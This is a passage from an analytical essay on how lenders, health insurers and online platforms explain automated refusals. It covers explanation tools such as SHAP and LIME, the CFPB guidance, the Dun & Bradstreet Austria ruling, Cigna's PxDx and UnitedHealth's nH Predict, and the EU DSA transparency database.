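LIME, a rival to SHAP, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behavior around one applicant. On the complex models, the inputs it selected were barely better than random ones. It did much better on the logistic regression, where changing the four inputs it selected overturned 16 percent of refusals, against 9 percent for the SHAP tools that ranked inputs by harm. A lender that tested LIME on a simple model and then installed a complex one could therefore be badly misled about how well LIME works.

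Small choices in how a lender uses a tool also affect how well it works. Some of the tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values, whether the inputs helped or hurt the applicant. This can put an input that helped her on the list of reasons for refusing her. On the complex models, these tools did worse than tools that listed only the inputs that hurt the applicant.

The 4 percent figure is encouraging because it means people who resembled a refused applicant on the four inputs were nearly always refused too. But a tool can pass this test by picking inputs that merely tend to accompany the ones the model relies on. The other test is closer to what a faithful reason requires, because it checks whether changing the stated factors changes the outcome. Even the best tools did poorly on it. Changing the factors they named overturned at most 15 percent of refusals by the complex models.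 Some of the 3,000 applicants were so far above the 10 percent limit that no four changes were likely to reverse their refusals. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each also has a small effect, so the four reasons may be the largest ones and still account for only a small part of the decision.

The tools' results also differed from one another. For the same complex model and the same applicant, two of the better SHAP tools shared, on average, fewer than two of the four inputs each picked. Some of these differences are trivial, since one tool might pick 30-day mortgage delinquencies where another picks 60-day ones. When Blattner and colleagues sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance or credit limit, agreement rose to 2.25 out of 4. Even so, two vendors could give an applicant noticeably different explanations of the same decision.

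*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) treats consistent reasons as vital for refusal letters. But consistency is reassuring only if the tools are good, because two bad tools can give the same reasons. A lender can also make reasons look more consistent by using broader categories, which tell the applicant less.

The researchers couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the phrases that customers read, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs. That step may lose a lot of information. Lenders have to explain a decision based on hundreds of inputs in about four phrases, and they often prefer broad ones, partly to avoid revealing how they choose customers.

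### A true reason that gives the applicant nothing to do

People often complain that applicants can't do much with reason codes. The woman in the scorecard example needs 35 more points. Both approved methods rank her recent credit applications as the first reason. That reason is true, but a perfect mark on that factor would add only 30 points, leaving her 5 short. If the letter also lists the length of her credit history, she can only wait for it to grow.

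Blattner and colleagues asked companies to suggest realistic changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of about eight changes per person, which would have led to approval for 80 percent of applicants. For one complex model, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which would have led to approval for 36 percent. For the other, they suggested 137 changes, which would have led to approval for 27 percent. Many of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year.

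A useful route to approval often involved different factors from the reasons for refusal, and for roughly a third of the applicants the two had no factors in common. A law that required lenders to give useful advice could therefore discourage them from giving the actual reasons. Advice is also harder to get right than reasons. An applicant told to pay down her credit cards might do so with a personal loan, which could leave her risk score about the same.

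The reasons in a refusal letter can be useful even if they don't tell the applicant how to get approved, which Regulation B does not require. If a letter cites late payments and the applicant has never paid late, she knows to look for an error in her credit report. If the lender gives her a reason that would apply equally to a friend it approved, she has grounds for suspicion. Both uses require the reason to be accurate, even if it gives her nothing to change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* makes the related point that the purposes of these letters affect what a faithful explanation has to disclose.

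I think the complaint is stronger against complex models than against the duty to give reasons. A lender using a scorecard could easily print the applicant's points beside the pass mark so that she can work out what would help. When a model has hundreds of interacting inputs, there may be no short explanation to print.

### What the regulator withdrew and what still applies

In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they relied on complex algorithms. Its guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), also reminded lenders that they had to "validate the accuracy" of methods that only approximate how a model decides, a description that fits tools such as LIME. The circular did not specify how to validate them.

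A second circular dealt with the sample letters in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons such as "length of employment." The CFPB (2023) concluded that a lender using AI could not rely on the checklist when none of the listed reasons was accurate or specific enough, as DSNews, a mortgage-industry publication, reported. A lender that refused someone over an unusual piece of data had to disclose it, even if it was not on the checklist.

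The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remained, and in August 2026 the commentary still required that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The regulation also still provides that "proper use" of the CFPB's sample forms satisfies the duty. A lender that ticks an inaccurate box is presumably not using the form properly, but no circular stating this is still in force.

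A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, eliminated the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group much more than others, even if the lender never considered race or sex. The rule also changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programs, but it did not change the duty to give reasons.

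Refusal letters can't replace the effects test. A lender might truthfully tell an applicant that her rent history counted against her, but only a comparison of many applicants would show that rent history was a proxy for race. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can be such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

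From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data would help an applicant find a wrong entry, but she would still need the reasons to know how much it mattered.

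### Whether the duty limits which models lenders use

Reason codes do little to constrain individual credit decisions. The software selects them only after calculating the score and applying the pass mark, so it would refuse the same people if the lender sent no refusal letters. If the duty to give reasons constrains lenders, it does so earlier, when they choose a model.

Blattner and colleagues report that many lenders have hesitated to adopt machine learning, or have adopted it only in limited forms, because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and comply with the rules. Some lenders build a model that is simple enough to understand directly. Others restrict a complex one, for example by requiring that predicted risk never falls as the number of late payments rises. This rules out some strange decisions and makes "late payments" a safer reason to give for a refusal.

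It is unclear how much of this comes from the duty to give reasons. Banks also have to satisfy supervisors that their models are sound, and lenders have had to check them for discrimination. All three requirements encourage lenders to use models that people can understand, and nobody has compared similar lenders with and without the duty to explain. Simpler models may also turn away people whom more accurate ones would have approved.

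Explanation tools may have weakened the limit that the duty to give reasons puts on a lender's choice of model. LIME and SHAP will produce four inputs for practically any model, however complicated, but their output doesn't show whether those are the right four. LIME's answers for the complex models were little better than random. A lender that only needs something to put in the letter can therefore use almost any model. The duty limits the choice only if someone checks the explanations, so the loss of the 2022 circular matters more than its modest legal status suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS. Unlike applicants, examiners can ask to see a lender's tests.

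### The European right to an explanation

The leading EU ruling on credit scores is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman the court calls CK, because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy enough. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting," and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

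An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and CK sued again. The court in the new case appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value.

The EU court instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that the complexity of the calculation is no excuse for withholding it. But sending her a formula, or a detailed account of every step, would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

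That suggestion would give CK more than Regulation B gives an American applicant. "Share of card limits in use" identifies a factor, whereas "you would have passed if you had used less than half your limit" also shows how much it mattered. American applicants hear sooner, however, because a lender must normally notify them of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. CK won her first judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025.

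The court ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by declaring its formula a trade secret, and that Austria can't keep a law that generally denies access in such cases. But the applicant doesn't automatically get to see everything. The company has to give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much to pass on.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and the Act counts most systems for scoring individuals' credit as high-risk. The right can also help when an employee signs off on the result, because it isn't confined to decisions made entirely by software.

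CK's case also shows how hard it is for an applicant to check an explanation. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated that her credit was very good, but she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to be relied on for €10 a month. She could see the contradiction because the company had sent her a good score. If it had sent a bad score with the wrong reasons, she would have had little cause to doubt them. The Austrian expert had proposed letting her compare her result with scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after her own. The EU court left it to the regulator or judge who sees the protected material to decide whether she may see such evidence.

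## Health-insurance refusals and the few who appeal

Reasons are supposed to help people challenge decisions. American health insurance is a good test of that, because insurers refuse millions of requests a year and patients can appeal, first to the insurer and often then to an outside reviewer. Few do. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests for treatment, and patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the refusals, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. More than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. (Medicare is the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry.)

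These were requests for prior authorization, an insurer's approval before treatment. The doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and the proposed treatment, often with medical records. Software can check whether the treatment needs approval and compare the request with the insurer's criteria. It can approve the easy cases immediately and pass the rest to a nurse, who approves them or refers them to a doctor. Software can also mark a request for refusal, in which case the quality of the decision depends heavily on how carefully the doctor reviews the request before signing the refusal.

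Medicare Advantage plans decided nearly 50 million requests to approve care in advance in 2023, almost two per member. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, decided fewer than 400,000, about one for every hundred people. Insurers also use software to sort bills that arrive after treatment. Cigna's PxDx, the best-documented system for refusing claims in bulk, works on these bills.

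### Fifty signatures in ten seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary." The refusal letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims. An investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that the same doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in a single month.

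Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," checked bills against a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each. If the diagnosis on a bill was not listed for that test or procedure, the software marked the bill for refusal and sent it to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to internal documents, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals over two months of 2022. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each file.

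Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the patient has already had the treatment. Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, explained that it was a cheap way to find claims the company had a right to refuse, and Cigna (2024) relied on his explanation in court. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm."

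According to Muney, refusing a claim by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. PxDx therefore often replaced automatic payment rather than a careful review by a doctor. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that Cigna would then refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

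Cigna also estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Even if it lost every one of those appeals, it would keep the money it saved by refusing the other 95 percent. At that rate, appeals can't do much to constrain an insurer, however good the reasons in its letters are.

The software refused van Terheyden's claim because two codes did not match, but Cigna's stated reason, "not medically necessary", made it sound as if someone had assessed his health. The mismatch would have been easy to explain. If Cigna had told him that his diagnosis was not on its list for that test, his doctor could have checked for a coding mistake or disputed the list.

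He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previously documented deficiency. This reason was more specific but not much better, because doctors document a deficiency by testing for it. It also could not have been the reason for the first refusal if nobody had opened his records by then. Although he is a doctor himself, he had to appeal a second time. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

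Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and in 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*. The patients say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." At that stage he had to assume the patients' account was true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

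A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that everyone refused through PxDx gets a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy applied. Three of the patients suing, including the lead plaintiff, had no such letter, and the judge dismissed their claims about PxDx. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, got a letter that mentioned PxDx but says he learned what PxDx was only from ProPublica's article. By August 2026 he was one of two named patients left. The two sides had proposed October 29 as the deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a wider class, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

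### A predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long someone leaving the hospital will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage plan, which a UnitedHealth company insured, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Potter reports that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over the program.

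According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth ends coverage based on the predicted length of stay, tells staff to keep stays within 1 percent of it, and disciplines or fires those who deviate. They also allege that staff refuse to show patients their nH Predict reports because they are proprietary.

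UnitedHealth denies all of this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage but not refuse it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

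No court has settled which account is right. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two claims based on the insurance contract, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not its source code or data. The court postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

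The court also cited a U.S. Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company that makes nH Predict. The timing suggests that the predictions contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the predictions alone. Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

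The prediction could affect when coverage ends even if UnitedHealth's account is completely accurate. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinators have the final say. Suppose the program predicts 17 days, so a coordinator reviews the patient on day 17 and a medical director decides that she no longer needs daily skilled care. The director may be right, but if the program had predicted 25 days, the coordinator might have waited another week to review her, and she would have kept receiving care until then. A letter can give the doctor's real reason and still leave out the prediction that affected when her coverage ended.

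Patients also have to decide whether to appeal before they see the explanation that would help them decide. When an elderly patient's coverage in a nursing facility is about to end, she receives a short notice. According to UnitedHealth Group, a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, "is given only if a member appeals." Federal rules govern both documents, so the practice is not unique to UnitedHealth.

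### Eighty percent of appeals is not eighty percent of refusals

The complaint is best known for alleging that nH Predict has a "90% error rate." The plaintiffs base this on their belief that over 90 percent of refusals are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth Group responds in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the figure appears to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the whole market.

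The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but they cite a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Rogin reported for PBS that insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them. Medicare Advantage patients appeal far more often. ProPublica reported in 2023, citing figures from the chair of a congressional committee, that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and won about 80 percent of those appeals.

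As with the veterans' court's remands, even an accurate reversal rate would measure errors only among the decisions that were appealed. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, patients appeal 10 of the refusals, and reviewers overturn 8. Nobody has checked the other 90, so the insurer could have made anywhere from 8 mistakes, if all 90 were right, to 98, if all 90 were wrong.

In Medicare Advantage in 2023, 12 percent of refusals were appealed and 80 percent of those were overturned. The same arithmetic puts the error rate between about 10 and 98 percent. Even the low end would mean more than 300,000 wrong refusals in a year.

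People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the unappealed refusals were probably right somewhat more often than the appealed ones. But patients also give up because they are ill, the bill is small, or the letter doesn't give them anything to dispute. If insurers write vague letters, some of the clearest mistakes may never be appealed.

The lower limit is also uncertain, because it counts every overturned refusal as a mistake. Some doctors presumably win by sending in a record that was missing the first time, much as veterans won with new evidence after a remand. The insurer may then have judged the original file correctly, even though it was wrong about the patient.

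More appeals would narrow the range. If patients appealed 30 of the 100 refusals and reviewers overturned 18, the number of mistakes would be between 18 and 88. Checking a random sample of the unappealed refusals would narrow it much faster. Suppose a larger insurer has the original proportions of appeals and reversals. If independent doctors check 200 of its unappealed refusals and find 40 wrong, *w* is about 20 percent and the overall error rate is about 26 percent, give or take 5 points. The insurer or its regulator would have to pay for that review, but 200 files is few compared with 3.2 million refusals.

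### A specific reason for every refusal

Since January 1, 2026, a federal rule has required many insurers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse prior authorization. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued the rule, CMS-0057-F, in 2024. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, and plans sold on the federal marketplace. It does not cover drugs, most employers' plans, or bills that arrive after treatment, so it would not have helped van Terheyden.

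The insurer has to give the reason to the doctor or other provider who made the request. This is sensible because a doctor who learns that the insurer wanted an X-ray report can send it the same day, whereas a patient may not know the report exists.

The rule requires insurers to publish figures each year, including the share of requests they refuse and the share they approve after appeal. It is too early to measure the rule's effect from these figures. The first set was due by March 31, 2026, and covered 2025, before insurers had to give specific reasons. The figures for 2026 are not due until the end of March 2027. They won't include the wording of the reasons, so anyone checking whether refusal letters have become more specific will have to collect the letters.

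The 2026 figures will also be hard to interpret. Better reasons might lead more patients to appeal, or they might reduce appeals by helping doctors fix and resubmit requests. The success rate of appeals could fall even as more patients benefit. In the example above, it drops from 80 to 60 percent when appeals rise from 10 to 30, although 10 more people get their treatment. For most of these insurers, shorter deadlines for deciding requests began on the same day, so the effects of the two changes will be difficult to separate.

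Even a specific reason may not be the real reason for a refusal. If an insurer had a language model find something missing from a refused request, that might not be why the software had marked it for refusal. The doctor might then waste a week supplying a document that makes no difference.

### Laws that require a doctor to decide

States have mostly tried to control automated refusals by requiring a clinician to make the decision. In California, only a licensed physician or a competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and since 2025 the law has expressly barred insurers from leaving that decision to AI. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals personally and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

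These laws may constrain insurers mainly by making refusals expensive. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, refusing a nerve test to save $135 loses money, and the insurer will probably go back to paying. Muney objects that hiring many more medical directors adds to the cost of health care, and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded treatment cheaply. UnitedHealth Group adds that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would control costs this way.

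Paying every small bill without review means paying for some useless tests, and a fixed list at least treats patients with the same codes alike. But two former Cigna doctors said the claims they signed lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex. With so little information, software can reliably find a mismatched code but is poorly equipped to judge whether a particular patient needed the test, which is what "medically necessary" implies.

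A law of this kind is hard to enforce because a signed letter doesn't show whether the doctor spent one second or ten minutes on the case. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamp software's output would have trouble complying with state law. Reporters discovered the rubber-stamping from Cigna's monthly spreadsheets, which listed how many cases each doctor had handled. Regulators who want to know whether doctors are making the decisions would do better to ask for records like these than for more detailed letters.

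State laws also have limited reach. Federal law exempts employers that pay for their workers' care themselves from most state insurance rules. It also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, although federal rules require a health professional to review those plans' refusals made on medical grounds.

In January 2026, CMS extended software-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in six states through a pilot called WISeR. Technology companies review requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the company must explain the refusal to the provider, who can correct the request and resubmit it as often as necessary. But the companies earn a share of the money their reviews save Medicare, so they may earn more when a doctor gives up after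 the first refusal than when the doctor uses the explanation to resubmit.

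## The EU's database of content-moderation reasons

American insurers' refusal letters go only to patients and their doctors, so it is hard to check whether they are becoming more specific. The European Union, by contrast, publishes the reasons online platforms give for moderating content. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, a platform that removes a post, delists a product or suspends an account must explain why to the user. It must also file the explanation, called a statement of reasons, in a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

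In early September 2026 the database held 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, according to the European Commission. That is about 21 million a day, from 367 platforms. Reading them as they arrive, at one minute each, would take more than 60,000 full-time workers. The platforms labeled 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

According to *EU DSA*, an unofficial monthly tally of the database, a few marketplaces dominate the volume, and Google Shopping alone delists products hundreds of millions of times a month. Much of the database therefore has little to do with political speech.

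### A notice for the user and a record for the public

Article 17 of the DSA applies to hosting services, meaning companies that store material for their users. When such a company restricts something because it considers it illegal or contrary to its own terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons." The duty covers removals, suspensions and measures a user might never notice, such as showing a post to fewer people.

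The company has to tell the user what it did, which facts and circumstances it relied on, and whether it used software to find the content or to make the decision. It has to name the law or the clause in its terms that it thinks the content breaks, and explain why. It also has to tell the user how to challenge the decision.

The law, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires the information given to users to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances." That is vague, but the next sentence of the law clarifies it somewhat by requiring that the information reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the available remedies. Suppose a marketplace tells a seller that her listing, which has five photos, breaks its image policy. She can't fix or defend the photos without knowing which one is at fault. If the software rejected the third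 photo because it detected a discount banner, the marketplace can reasonably be expected to tell her so.

A company does not have to provide a statement if it has no contact details for the user, if an authority ordered the removal, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content," which roughly means spam.

Article 24(5) creates the database. The article applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' material to the public, but exempts most small companies. Platforms must send the database their decisions and statements "without undue delay," with personal data removed. It opened in September 2023, at first for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 17 has applied to platforms of every size since February 2024 (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023, *The DSA Transparency Database*).

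A record in the database is a form with fixed fields. The most important ones, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, are these:

| Field | Required | What the platform enters |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ground | Yes | Either "illegal content" or "incompatible with terms and conditions" |
| Category | Yes | One of 16, such as "Scams and/or fraud" or "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" |
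| Facts and circumstances | Yes | Free text, up to 5,000 characters |
| Law or clause relied on | Yes | Free text, up to 500 characters |
| Why the content breaks it | Yes | Free text, up to 2,000 characters |
| Link to the law or clause | No | A web address |
| Keywords | No | For example "nudity" or "phishing" |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Yes | Fully, partially or not automated |

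A platform's software can submit up to 100 records at once. The database returns an error if a required field is empty or the platform picks an option that doesn't exist, but it accepts any sentence as free text.

### What outsiders cannot see

The database does not contain the post, photo or listing that a platform restricted, so a researcher can learn that a platform removed a video for hate speech but can't watch the video there. It also leaves out the user's options for redress, which the European Commission considers relevant only to that user.

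The lack of content is a serious limitation because nobody can check whether the stated reason is true, or whether the platform left up another video that was just as bad. Giving reasons is supposed to encourage platforms to treat like cases alike. This is one of its main purposes, but the database's millions of reasons come without the cases needed for comparison. Researchers also can't repeat the test they used on credit models, in which they changed the stated factors to see whether the decision changed.

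A record may also be less detailed than the notice the user received. The notice might include a link to the post, a screenshot or the name of a product that the platform removes before submitting the record. A vague record therefore doesn't prove that the user was given a poor explanation.

Boilerplate in the database suggests that something has gone wrong. The law requires platforms to file the statement itself, minus personal data, and "your third photo has a discount banner" contains no personal data. A platform that files boilerplate is either leaving out the specific reasons it gave sellers or failing to give sellers specific reasons at all. Finding out which requires both the text sent to the seller and the text filed in the database.

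Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, possibly including the underlying content, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports that this access has not proved reliable so far. Researchers also have limited time to use the database, because statements drop out of the public search after 180 days and the Commission moves the downloadable files into an internal archive after 540 days.

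### One text for 68 million decisions

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements that the largest platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. This is early evidence, as the database was two months old. The platforms cited their own terms as the ground for their decisions in 99.8 percent of the statements and the law in the other 0.2 percent.

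That doesn't mean nearly everything the platforms restricted was legal. Their terms usually ban fraud and threats too, and it is easier to apply one set of terms than the laws of 27 countries. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analyzed 439 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first four months. They found that 99 percent of the decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. This fits the use of a single set of terms, because decisions based on national laws would have differed more between countries.

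The 99.8 percent figure refers to the decision ground, which platforms report in a separate field from the category. Ranucci and colleagues treat it as the share of statements filed under the catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions." But a platform that removes a threat under its own rules gives its terms as the ground and can still choose "Violence" as the category. The catch-all category also didn't have its present name in 2023, since it replaced one called "Scope of platform service" in July 2025.

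Google Shopping filed 52.2 percent of the statements in the sample, or about 68 million. In 99.5 percent of them, it filled in the free-text field for facts and circumstances with the same template, which includes the words "we take various information into consideration when making a decision" and lists examples such as product data and website quality. The template describes what Google might look at in any case, but gives no facts about the particular case.

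Information theory offers a way to measure how little such a field conveys. The information in a field, in bits, is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of records that contain each text. A field that contains one of two texts equally often, like a coin toss, carries 1 bit. A field that never changes carries none. If Google Shopping used one text 99.5 percent of the time and a single other text for the rest, the field carried

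0.995 × log₂(1/0.995) + 0.005 × log₂(1/0.005) ≈ 0.007 + 0.038 ≈ 0.045 bits.

A reader would have to open about 22 records to learn as much as from one coin toss. That figure assumes only two texts, which is a little harsh, but even if each of the remaining 340,000 or so statements had its own text, the field would carry only about 0.14 bits per record.

A low number would be appropriate if Google Shopping had delisted 99.5 percent of the products for the same reason, but it recorded several reasons in the separate field for the clause relied on. It cited promotional text over an image in 37 percent of cases, a rule on personalized advertising about sexual interests in 21 percent, and a similar rule about personal hardships in 12 percent. The shares that Kaushal and colleagues report imply that this field carried at least 2.4 bits, more than 50 times as much as the facts.

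So Google Shopping did give some reasons. A seller who learns that her photo has promotional text on it knows roughly what to fix. But the statement omits facts, such as which photo and which text, that she would need to argue that the software had misread a brand name as an advertisement.

The calculation measures how much the entries vary, not whether they are true. If a language model wrote a different paragraph for each of the 68 million products, the field would carry 26 bits, the maximum possible, even if every paragraph were wrong about what triggered the delisting.

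Other platforms were no better. TikTok used one sentence in 98.5 percent of its statements: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." This may well be true, but the sentence adds nothing because the form already has a field for that information. Facebook and Instagram each used only two sentences, one saying that content had broken the terms of use and the other saying that an account had. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms in every statement, so the field for the clause it relied on carried no information.

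AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, was the exception. It told one seller that a product's brand name had been entered incorrectly, and another that a product looked confusingly like a particular logo. Most of its text was in Chinese, which is harder for European researchers to use but presumably suits many of its sellers. AliExpress filed roughly 650,000 statements in those ten days, too many for people to write individually, so it must have relied largely on software to produce specific reasons.

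### Checking the database against the platforms' own reports

Platforms might just have needed time to get used to the database. The Commission also tried to help by requiring them, from July 2025, to use standard templates for the transparency reports in which they periodically publish totals. It adjusted the database to match, so both sources should now describe the same decisions and researchers can compare them.

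Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, did this for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements from eight social media platforms. The clearest comparison is for own-initiative actions, which a platform takes under its terms without anyone having sent it a notice:

| Platform | In the database (millions) | In its own report (millions) |
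|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The figures for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertisements match fairly well. For videos, comments and other user content, YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions but filed only 0.17 million statements, or about one for every 176 actions.

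Different labels can't explain this gap. YouTube filed 51.88 million statements, and nearly 49 million of them concerned advertisements. Even if all the others belonged in the user-content row, they would total less than 3 million, leaving 27 million actions without a statement.

The exception for spam might explain some of the gap. YouTube doesn't owe a statement when it removes deceptive high-volume commercial content, but it would still count the removal in its report. If most of the 30 million actions were against spam, YouTube may have followed the law. It is a problem that nobody can tell from the two totals, since a missing statement looks the same whether the platform was exempt or ignored the duty.

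X filed only about 220,000 statements, all on the ground of illegal content, and none for the nearly 21 million own-initiative actions in its report. It marked nearly all of these decisions as made without any automation and on the day the content appeared. That is hard to believe, because people often report older posts and reviewers have backlogs. Trujillo and colleagues call it implausible. X may have used software and wrongly labeled the decisions as manual, or it may have copied one date into both fields, which would make some of the dates wrong.

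Papaevangelou and Votta had already found the same combination of manual, same-day decisions in X's statements from 2023 and early 2024, although X acknowledged in its transparency reports that it used automated tools. They also cite *The DSA Transparency Database*, which found that X filed 466,000 statements for an early period in which it reported more than 2 million actions.

The totals for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, match those in its own reports. But it labeled none of the decisions in its 237 million statements as fully automated, even though its reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labeled 99 percent of its decisions as partially automated but reported very high levels of full automation. The companies may be reading "fully automated" narrowly. For example, if an employee removes one photo and software then deletes 10,000 copies of it, a company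 might not count those deletions as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define the terms more precisely.

The automation fields are the part of a statement most directly meant to show how a platform reached its decision, but they seem to be among the least reliable. The Commission's 43 percent is therefore based on labels that platforms chose, and the real share of fully automated decisions could be much higher.

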